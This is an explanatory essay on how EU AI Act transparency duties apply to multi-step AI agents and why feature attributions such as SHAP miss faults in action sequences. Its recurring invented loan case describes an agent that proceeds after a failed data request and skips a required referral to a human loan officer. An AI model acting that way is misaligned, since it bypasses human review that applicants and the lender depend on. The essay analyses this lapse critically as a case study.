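# Explaining sequences of actions by AI agents under transparency duties

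## From explaining a prediction to explaining a sequence of actions

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using other software and responding to the results. Businesses use agents in customer service, recruitment, accounting and software development to send emails, issue refunds and change databases. A person affected by such an action may want to know why it happened, and transparency duties (obligations, mostly legal, to disclose how an automated system works or why it produced a result) may entitle them to an explanation. Most methods for producing explanations, and much of the law, date from a time when an automated decision meant one output for one input, such as a credit score for an applicant. An agent reaches its result through a chain of steps, so an accurate account of the last step can leave out whatever went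 wrong earlier.

### Agents and tool calls

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category, but the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents, which act on their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools as needed, from "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated agents.

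*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a list of traits that is more useful for explanation. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. A credit score has none of these traits, so explaining one never required explaining a sequence of actions. The paper also stresses that the agent is the whole system and the language model is only one component, which may come from a different company with its own duties.

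An agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a database query, a payment or an email. Under the Model Context Protocol, a published specification for connecting language models to other software, each tool has a unique name, a description and a schema for the inputs it expects. The model sends the name and the inputs, and the software returns a result. The specification recommends that a person be able to deny a call, but it leaves developers free to build the interface as they like, and by default the model chooses which tool to call and when. If the outside service fails, the model receives the error as an ordinary result with a flag on it, so that it can correct the request and try again. The model may also take another route or carry on without the information, so a failed call need not end the run.

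### An invented loan case

In an invented example, a lender's agent handles an application for a loan of 12,000 euros. It reads the application form, queries a credit bureau and requests three monthly bank statements. One of the requests fails, and the agent continues with two statements, which show disposable income of 380 and 440 euros. It averages these to 410 euros, which is below the lender's threshold of 450, and sends a refusal. Under the lender's written rules, any result within 10% of the threshold (405 to 495 euros) goes to a loan officer, but the agent does not refer the case.

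The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional activity. The lender in the invented case is the deployer. If it bought the agent from a software company, that company is the provider, but if it built the agent for its own use under its own name, the lender is both. Article 3 mentions "affected persons" without defining them. Here the term means anyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions touch, whether or not they use the agent. This includes the loan applicant and could include a joint account holder whose spending appears on the applicant's statements. Because the agent assesses creditworthiness, the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk, the category with the strictest requirements short of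 a ban.

### The run as states, actions and observations

A model that makes a single prediction is a function, y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output. For agents, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, replace the pair of x and y with a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t (including its memory contents), aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is what it observes as a result. The run ends in the state s_T. "Action sequence" is a plainer name for the same thing, and its stored record is an execution trace. The invented loan case is written out this way below.

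| t | State (s) | Action (a) | Observation (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An application to handle | Read the form | A request for 12,000 euros |
| 1 | Form read | Query the credit bureau | The bureau's reply |
| 2 | Form and bureau reply | Request three monthly statements | Two statements (380 and 440 euros) and one failure |
| 3 | Two months of income, one missing | Average the two figures | 410 euros |
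| 4 | 410 euros against a threshold of 450 | Send the refusal | Refusal sent |
| 5 | Application closed | | |

An action can be internal reasoning as well as a tool call, so the averaging has its own row. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) models an agent as producing each action from the entire history of observations and actions so far, not just the previous row. The failure at step 2 was therefore still available to the agent at step 4, when the refusal went out.

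The table has no row for the missed referral because an action sequence contains only what the agent did. A reader can find the omission only by comparing the table with the lender's written rule.

### What SHAP and LIME give

The two best-known methods for explaining a single output are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. LIME explains the prediction for one patient with a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get the weights, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with features switched off at random and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one with only a few features, to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The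 simple model is meant to match the complex one only for records similar to this patient's.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, splits the output into a sum:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

The base value φ₀ is the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. Each further φ is the share of one of the M input features. The shares are calculated with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In an example separate from the loan case, suppose a score has an expected value of 20 when nothing is known, 30 when only income is known, 24 when only savings are known, and 40 when both are known. Income adds 10 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 13. Savings add 4 if they come first and 10 if they come second, so their share is 7. The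 base value and the two shares add up to the output (20 + 13 + 7 = 40). Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output meets three conditions. The parts must sum to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes must not lose share.

These methods can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

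People tend to read more into an explanation than it contains, even when it covers only one output. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) discuss counterfactual explanations, which give a similar case with a different outcome. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. If she sets out to save the difference over two years, she assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation whether it is.

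### What "disposable income too low" leaves out

Suppose the applicant in the invented case asks why the lender refused, and someone applies SHAP to the last step, the comparison that led to the refusal. Disposable income would be the feature that lowered the result. In a linear model with independent features, its contribution is its weight times the difference between 410 and the average applicant's disposable income. The resulting explanation, "disposable income too low", is true of that step, since 410 is less than 450.

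But SHAP takes its inputs as given, and 410 is an input to the last step. SHAP therefore doesn't show what happened in steps 2 and 3, where the agent asked for three months of statements but based the figure on two. Treating each monthly statement as a feature would not help, because the missing statement would get a share of exactly zero under the condition Lundberg and Lee call missingness. A developer could add "number of statements received" as an input, which might then get a share. However, this works only for gaps the developer foresaw, and it would still not explain why the agent continued with two statements.

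The missing month could have mattered in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the run as it stands. If the figure for that month had been 530 euros or more, the three-month average would have reached the threshold of 450. If it had been less than 395, the average would have dropped below 405, outside the band for referral, and the agent could have refused without involving anyone.

The missed referral is a clearer fault. The agent had a figure of 410, and the lender's rule required it to refer that result to a loan officer, whatever the third statement contained. The officer might also have refused the loan, but a person would have reviewed a borderline case with a month of evidence missing. A counterfactual explanation would make things worse by telling the applicant that 40 euros more a month would have been enough, when a result of 450 is also inside the band and should also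 have gone to the officer.

One could instead run SHAP on the whole agent, treating everything from application form to refusal as one large function, but this would require running the agent many times. It would also attribute the refusal only to the fields of the form, missing the failed request, which came from outside partway through the run. Another option is to explain each step separately. Chaduvula and colleagues think this can be informative if one also knows which other actions were available and what state the agent was in, and has some way to combine the local explanations into an account of the run. Without that, in their experiments, attribution could rank the kinds of fault associated with failure across many runs but could not reliably locate the fault in a given run.

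*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a structural reason for the difficulty. In a run, a later component makes a new decision, which does not happen within a single prediction. A step can therefore have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, purely because it changed what a later step did. The failed request, for example, affected the outcome only through the average that the agent then computed. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that explaining components one at a time cannot reveal failures that arise from their interaction over time.

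So a run raises questions that a list of influential inputs is not designed to answer. Why did the agent choose this tool and average two figures when it could have requested the third statement again? Why did it act while a month was still outstanding? Where did the error enter? Failed requests are common, so there is a good case for placing the error one step later, when the agent treated two months as three. And why did it not stop and refer the case? The invented case does not specify whether the agent's instructions included the referral rule. If they did, the agent failed to follow it; otherwise, the fault lies with whoever set the agent up.

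Questions of this sort are older than language models. *Explainable Planning* (2017) lists them for planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Users may ask why the planner took an action, or why it didn't do what they would have done instead. In that paper, "because it got me closer to the goal" does not count as an answer. A better answer can be checked against the planner's explicit model of the available actions and their effects, but an agent built on a language model usually has no such model.

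### Disclosure, records and explanation

"Transparency" covers several activities that happen at different times. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes what can be explained before an automated decision from what can be explained after it. Before a decision, one can explain only how the system works in general, because the reasons for a particular decision do not exist yet. The exception is a simple, fully disclosed model, whose result a person could in principle work out in advance. After a decision, one can explain both the system and the particular decision. In the paper's example of credit scoring, one can explain beforehand which kinds of data count and what the score is for, and afterwards a person's score and how the data produced it.

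A credit score can often be recomputed from the same inputs and model, but an agent's run depends on what outside services returned at the time. A request that failed during the run might succeed today. Unless someone keeps a record during the run, it may be impossible to explain afterwards. Transparency duties for agents therefore have three parts: disclosure before use, records during use and explanation afterwards.

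In the invented case, disclosure would cover the 450-euro threshold, the use of three monthly statements and the referral rule. It could not have included the failed request. The record would contain that failure, along with the two figures and the average. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes starting such a record before the first action, with the agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and applicable policies. It then proposes logging tool use and intermediate results during the run, and human approvals and overrides when the agent escalates a matter. The initial entries are important but easy to neglect. If the log of the loan run contained every tool call but not the referral rule, a reader could not tell that the agent had anything to refer.

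A record of an agent's steps does not by itself explain them. Jang and Sundar (2026) observe in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that ChatGPT's agent mode displays its steps as it works, but that there are too many for users to review, which may make users less inclined to oversee the agent at all. Shorter notes can leave out the agent's reasons. In the user study in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked having a note beside each step but often could not tell from it why the agent had taken that step. One complained that the agent had not explained why it chose one of several options, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

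To turn a record into an explanation, someone has to select what mattered and compare it with a standard. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) offers one way to do this. The method breaks the agent's task into separate requirements and checks whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence that it is. If "establish three months of disposable income" is a requirement in the invented case, the two answers differ at step 3, where the agent computes its average with evidence for only two months. The missed referral would show up in the same way, but only if someone had listed the lender's rule as a requirement.

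## Working out which transparency duties apply

Under the EU AI Act, two companies running the same agent software can owe very different disclosures. Their duties depend on whether the agent counts as an AI system, what each company uses it for, who built it and who runs it, and whose interests its actions affect. It makes sense to answer these questions in that order, because the use determines whether the strictest duties exist, and who carries them matters only if they do.

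### Whether an agent counts as an AI system

The Act has no legal category of agent, so whether it covers an agent depends on its general definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Nannini and colleagues check each clause of this definition and find that an agent meets them all. The clause on autonomy covers both an agent that asks a person to confirm every action and one that never asks. An agent that accumulates memory shows adaptiveness, and one that changes a database influences its surroundings. They think the legislature chose functional wording so that it would not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed.

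The European Commission reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) and usually has an interface, and a model with an interface is a system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Some software sold as an agent may still fall outside the definition because it does not infer anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, exclude simple automatic responses such as out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. A script that compares an income with a threshold and sends a fixed letter would probably be excluded too. A system falls within the definition once it uses a language model to choose which tool to call next.

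### What the company uses the agent for

Nannini and colleagues work out an agent's duties from the field in which it works, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The agent's design is of little help, because most agents share the same basic design. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. An accounting agent that checks supplier invoices and triggers payments is not on the list, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness is, under point 5(b). A coding agent usually has to meet only Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. If its code ends up in digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's security law for such products) also applies.

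An agent's classification can change even if its software stays the same. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds is normally outside Annex III, but Annex III covers it once a company connects it to credit or insurance decisions. Whoever plans such a change has to check the classification again.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if, under certain conditions, it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration of exempted systems. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must still document its assessment that the system is not high-risk, and national authorities can ask to see this documentation. An agent that refuses loans without a person checking would be unlikely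 to qualify for the exemption.

Article 13, the Act's main provision on describing a system's abilities and limits, applies only to high-risk systems. It therefore does not require a description of the limits of an agent that can issue refunds or delete files but has no high-risk use. Consumer law fills part of this gap for consumers who buy an AI service, but not for businesses that deploy an agent. The European Commission points out that traders must describe the main characteristics of a service before a consumer is bound by a contract, and that AI functionality may be one of them.

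### Who is provider and who is deployer

A company becomes a provider if it takes another firm's generative system, modifies it (with new training data, for instance) and puts the result into service under its own name. The first provider remains responsible for the original system. It is harder to determine when changes to an agent already in use amount to what the Act calls a substantial modification, which is covered in a later section.

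According to the European Commission, a company has the "authority" that makes it a deployer when it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. It doesn't need technical control, so a business that rents an agent running entirely on the vendor's servers is still the deployer. The business remains the deployer if contractors operate the agent for it, and its employees are not separate deployers. A company that commissions work from an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

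If a third company made the language model, that company answers for the model and the agent's provider answers for the agent.

The last question is who is affected by the agent's actions. This includes people who never chose to use the agent, such as the seller's staff when an agent negotiates a purchase. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's basic task is to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person.

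### Article 13, item by item

Article 13 requires a high-risk system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions for use. The table paraphrases the minimum contents of those instructions from the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the amendments up to 27 July 2026. The last column gives a possible use of each item for an agent. The Act does not spell out these uses.

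| Item in Article 13(3) | What the instructions must contain | Possible content for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Whom to ask about a run |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | The tasks the agent is for |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Success rates on whole tasks, and the effect of a failed tool call |
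| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Tools or permissions that are dangerous in combination |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | Whether the agent can show its steps or give reasons |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular persons or groups | Error rates for, say, self-employed applicants |
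| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training, validation and test data | The documents and data sources the agent needs |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately | What a "completed" task does and doesn't guarantee |
| (c) | Any changes to the system and its performance that the provider fixed in advance at the first conformity assessment | Planned additions of tools or memory |
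| (d) | The human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | When the agent hands over to a person |
| (e) | Computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, and maintenance, including software updates | How often the provider updates the agent |
| (f) | Where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret logs under Article 12 | Where the execution trace is and how to read it |

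Two of the things a deployer most needs to know about an agent fit fairly clearly under these items. An escalation boundary, the condition under which the agent must stop and pass a matter to a person, is a human oversight measure, so it belongs in item (d). The log mechanism belongs in item (f).

A capability envelope, meaning everything the agent is able and permitted to bring about, is harder to fit into the list. Item (b) as a whole covers the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", and the intended purpose narrows those down, but the list does not mention tools or permissions. The envelope also depends on what the deployer connects the agent to, which a provider writing instructions for many customers cannot know. The provider can state what the agent can do with each kind of access, and the deployer can then work out the envelope for its own installation.

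A behavioural limit fits these items worst. It is something the agent is stated not to do even though its tools would allow it, such as contacting an applicant's employer. "Limitations of performance" most naturally means how well a system does its job. A cautious provider could still put a behavioural limit there, or under the intended purpose, but no item clearly requires one.

The wording requires even less about action sequences. The closest item is (b)(iv), on information relevant to explaining the output. It applies only "where applicable", so it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to build an agent that can explain itself. It also concerns the output, and the Act does not require the instructions to describe how one step led to the next. No item expressly requires them to cover the agent's tools, the usual order of its steps or what it does when a request fails. Because the provider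 writes the instructions in advance, they cannot explain a particular run.

Article 13 can arguably be read more broadly. Its first paragraph requires transparency in the system's "operation", and a deployer often cannot interpret an agent's result without knowing the steps that led to it. For example, a credit refusal based on two bank statements means something different from one based on three, even if the refusal letters are identical. One could also treat each tool call as an output, because the definition in Article 3(1) counts decisions that influence the system's surroundings as outputs. On either argument, the provider would have to give deployers some way to see intermediate steps. The argument from "operation" is stronger because it rests on the article's stated purpose. Treating every database query as an output would make the instructions unreadable, and Article 13 also requires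 them to be concise.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces its first paragraph from the consolidated law. Under that paragraph, providers must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.

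The final guidelines explain how this duty applies to agents. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, compares them with the draft of May 2026 and lists the passages on agents among the additions. According to the European Commission, the duty covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with other people while it carries out a task. The Commission's examples include making bookings, managing correspondence and negotiating contracts. An exchange counts even if it is only one message and one reply, or if the agent starts it. The duty does not cover calls between machines that are not meant to reach a person.

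A provider often can't know in advance who its agent will deal with. For example, an agent built to search for suppliers might email one. When the provider can't know, the Commission wants it to design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is AI whenever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including someone who represents a company.

The Commission's guidelines say that agents "must" be designed to disclose both that they are artificial and the person on whose behalf they act, although Article 50(1) mentions only the first. The Commission justifies this by the need for transparency about where an action comes from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable for the consequences. The guidelines are non-binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that leaves out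 the principal's name is therefore going against the Commission's reading of the law, but it is unsettled whether it is also breaking the law. The provider can easily comply by adding a field that each deployer fills in with its own name.

People who instruct an agent should also get reminders that AI is at work. These should come at key steps, such as when the person authorises something or when the agent reports back. The guidelines extend this to moments when the agent relies on output from other AI systems. The reminders come closer than the rest of Article 50 to transparency during a run, but they need not reveal which steps the agent took or why.

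One prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. Periodic reminders are likely to be needed in riskier settings, including financial advice, insurance and complaints handling, and where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. The agent must also disclose its nature when someone asks. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is a vague word like "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. The Commission suggests putting a label at the top of an email written by an agent.

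The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, as does an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI, but a helpdesk chatbot for the public does not. The Commission reasons that people can know such systems exist without recognising one in a conversation, and that recognising one is getting harder.

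### Why intermediate steps need no mark

Article 50(2) sets a separate duty for providers of systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video. They must mark the output in a machine-readable form, for example with a watermark or metadata, and ensure that others can detect the mark. The duty applies to an agent when its action produces AI-generated content that people can perceive.

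The marking duty does not cover an agent's intermediate steps. The European Commission names reasoning and chain of thought (the text a model writes before it answers or acts) as intermediate processing that needs no mark. Source code is also exempt, as are web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, and messages between agents that no person sees. The rule is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content so that it doesn't deceive them, and a database query that no person reads cannot deceive anyone in this way.

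An agent's intermediate steps can still matter legally. The exemption covers only the watermark or label, and the Commission states that complying with Article 50 does not replace duties elsewhere in the Act. For high-risk systems, the record-keeping rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) may require someone to keep a record of a step that needs no mark.

Providers and deployers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules on AI-generated content. The code covers marking under Article 50(2) and the labelling of deepfakes and certain published texts under Article 50(4). It does not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so providers of agents have only the Act and the guidelines to follow there.

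Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the supervisory authority, including affected people who don't use the agent.

### The timetable and the late standards

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In July 2026, the European Union moved that date but kept the starting date for the main Article 50 duties, giving only some providers extra time for marking.

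| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and creditworthiness |
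| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I |

The extra time for marking did not apply to the duty to inform people, so an agent that both converses and generates text had to meet that duty from August, even if its provider could wait until December to mark the text.

High-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new requirements start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. They can stay in use, and the provider can keep supplying units of the same type and model. For agents, the exemption may not last long, since a provider that wants to replace the language model or add tools has to consider whether the change is significant. The exemption does not affect the duties in Article 50.

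The legislature's reasons for the delay included late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means for an agent.

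The most important draft here is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues reported that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. Only the quality management standard had completed that stage, in January. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

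### What the rules for models pass on to agent builders

Someone who builds an agent on another company's language model depends on that company for information. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build it into their own systems. This documentation helps the agent's builder write its own instructions, but it covers only the model. The builder still has to find out what the model does with the tools and permissions it has given the agent.

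Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. How autonomously a model can act and what tools it can use may decide whether the European Commission designates it as one of these. Its provider must then manage the risks, including those from the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for this. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

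An agent builder can benefit from this work but cannot cite it as proof of its own compliance. The European Union notes that the codes of practice under the Act have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Assessing whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack also doesn't show whether a lending agent refers borderline cases to a loan officer.

Marking is the clearest example of a measure that companies can pass down the supply chain. Article 50 does not apply to models as such, but the European Commission encourages model providers to build in marking so that companies further down can use it. The agent's provider may rely on the model provider's watermark but remains responsible for showing that it meets the legal requirements.

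### Whether the existing law is enough

Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers agents in principle and needs no separate category for them, because it regulates what a system does and what it is for. In their view, the details belong in the standards, which can't work unless they deal with agents. A standard on human oversight must account for the fact that no person approves each step when a system acts over many steps. If a cybersecurity standard covers systems with tools, it must address which tools a system may use and where in the software that limit is enforced.

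Others are less confident. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the coming standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also cite similar concerns from the European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. Legal scholars have raised a more structural objection, that the Act assumes a distinct product with a stable risk profile and fixed roles for the companies involved, whereas an agent can adapt, delegate tasks and act through a chain of other companies' tools. If one agent delegates a task to another, for example, it may be unclear who is the provider of what.

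Nannini and colleagues reply that this literature overlooks the standards and the other EU laws that apply alongside the Act. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the Act in isolation. But when they wrote, most of the standards were confidential drafts, and they say that they inferred the contents from what the law requires. Such inferences are weak evidence of what a committee will put in a standard. They also find that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, which is less reassuring than their general thesis. This could mean that the law works, because it keeps such agents off the market, or that it sets requirements without telling builders how to meet them.

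The July guidelines offer some evidence for both sides. They show that the Commission can apply a technology-neutral article to agents in useful detail without waiting for new legislation. But their most specific duty for agents, to disclose whom the agent acts for, does not appear in the article, and a court may not uphold it.

The critics are more convincing, for now, on the narrower question of explaining action sequences. The Act covers agents, but Article 13 does not clearly require anyone to make the steps of a run understandable. A good standard could add this requirement without any change to the Act by specifying what transparent "operation" means for a system that acts in steps. If the standard on transparency treats an agent as just another system with an input and an output, there will still be no clear duty to explain the steps in between.

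### The duties in the loan case

In the invented loan case, the agent is an AI system because it worked out its own way to continue when one of the three bank statements failed to arrive, where a fixed script might have stopped. It falls under Annex III because it is used to assess a person's creditworthiness. The lender is the deployer, and the loan officer who should have received the case is not a separate deployer. The credit bureau and the applicant's bank are not deployers either, because they only answered the agent's requests and had no authority over its use.

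If the run takes place in December 2026, Article 50 applies but the high-risk duties do not yet. The applicant's form and the agent's refusal probably count as an interaction, because the European Commission accepts a single message and reply as one. The provider must therefore have designed the agent so that the applicant learns she is dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. A notice on the application page would satisfy this better than a line in the refusal, which arrives when the exchange is over. The obviousness exception does not apply, because anyone might apply for a loan. If the agent also follows the guidelines on disclosing its principal, it names the lender, which the applicant presumably already knows.

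The marking duty depends on how the letter was written. If the language model composed the text, the provider must ensure that the text carries a machine-readable mark. If the agent sent a standard letter written by the lender's staff, the provider could argue that the agent merely reproduced existing content, which the guidelines exempt. The query to the credit bureau, the failed request and the averaging of 380 and 440 euros need no mark in either case. The lender and its supplier could therefore comply fully with Article 50 without the applicant learning that a month of evidence was missing.

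If the lender instead first puts the agent into service in January 2028, Article 13 requires instructions for use, and several of the required items relate directly to what went wrong. The requirement of three monthly statements would naturally go under (b)(vi), which covers the specification of input data. A failed request to a bank is a foreseeable event that affects accuracy, so the provider should cover it under (b)(ii). Under (d), the instructions would describe how the agent refers cases to a person. However, the band of 405 to 495 euros is the lender's own rule. A software company selling to many lenders would explain only how to set such a band, and someone at the lender would still have to enter it.

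All of this information goes to the lender. If the lender built the agent for itself, it writes the instructions for its own staff. The applicant gets one further notice under Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The lender can combine this notice with the Article 50 notice. A joint account holder whose spending appears on the statements gets neither notice, because she does not interact with the agent and the decision is not about her. To learn the reasons for the refusal, the applicant has to rely on Article 86 of the Act and data protection law.

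## Describing what the agent can and may do

A capability envelope describes what an agent can and may bring about. It is worth writing even though Article 13 does not clearly require one. In the invented loan case, the lender could have used an envelope to check, before the first application arrived, whether the agent was able to refuse someone on two months of evidence.

### Ability, permission and reliability

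The statement "The agent processes loan applications" can mean that the underlying model can do the task, that the agent has the access it needs, or that tests have shown it does the task well. A reader cannot tell which is meant, and one can be true without the others.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the cycle of planning, acting and observing, and turns the model's text into actions. The scaffold connects the model to tools, files and services. For example, a model may be able to write a refusal letter, but it cannot send one until someone connects it to an email system. After that, the agent can send letters even if nobody has tested how well it decides who should get one.

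An envelope should therefore state ability, permission and reliability separately, each with its own evidence. The model provider's documentation covers the model's abilities, and the deployer can find the permissions in its own configuration. Establishing reliability requires testing the whole agent on whole tasks with the tools it will use, including when some of those tools fail.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows why tests should include these failures. Akhtyamov simulated a credit pipeline with 23,000 cases, each of which needed evidence from several outside sources that might not respond. In 15.6% of cases, necessary evidence was missing and the case should have gone to a person. A version of the pipeline that ignored whether the sources had answered decided 55.1% of those cases anyway. The pipeline contained no language model, so this figure doesn't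 estimate how often real agents would do the same. But the loan agent made the same kind of mistake, and measuring accuracy only on complete files would not have revealed it.

### An inventory of effects

Nannini and colleagues recommend listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. This list is a good basis for an envelope, but it also needs to include whether anyone can undo each effect.

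Each entry should describe what the action changes. "Uses the email tool" is too vague, because the same tool may let an agent read, send and delete messages. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes read access, write access, external communications, data exports, financial actions and changes to identities. It also suggests capping the agent's running costs, since repeated planning and tool calls can become expensive.

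The entry for data should cover what the agent keeps as well as what it reads, because stored memory can influence later cases. For each connected system, it helps to record whose credentials the agent uses. If an agent with a manager's credentials takes requests from junior staff, they can get it to do things they have no right to do themselves.

The people an agent affects are the easiest to miss, particularly when it delegates work to other agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard for AI impact assessments, has no method for tracing the people those other agents affect.

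For the invented loan agent, the inventory might look like this.

| External action | Data | Connected system | People affected | Can the lender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the form | Applicant's details, amount requested | Lender's application system | Applicant | The action changes nothing |
| Query the credit bureau | Identity, credit history | Credit bureau | Applicant | Not if the bureau keeps a record of the query |
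| Request bank statements | Income and spending | Applicant's bank | Applicant, any joint account holder | The lender can delete its copy but cannot undo having used it |
| Send a decision letter | The decision | Email | Applicant | The lender can reopen the case, but the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere by then |

This table omits the step where the agent averaged the monthly figures, because that step is internal and has no outside effect of its own. Yet that is where the agent treated two months as three. An inventory of actions is therefore only a starting point for an envelope, which must also state the conditions under which the agent may take each action.

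### Why the envelope cannot list sequences

Describing an agent by listing every sequence of steps it could take and marking the acceptable ones quickly becomes impractical. An agent with eight tools that takes six steps has 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences of tools. With twelve steps, it has about 69 billion. These counts leave out each call's inputs and result. For example, two runs can use the same six tools in the same order and differ only in who receives the final email.

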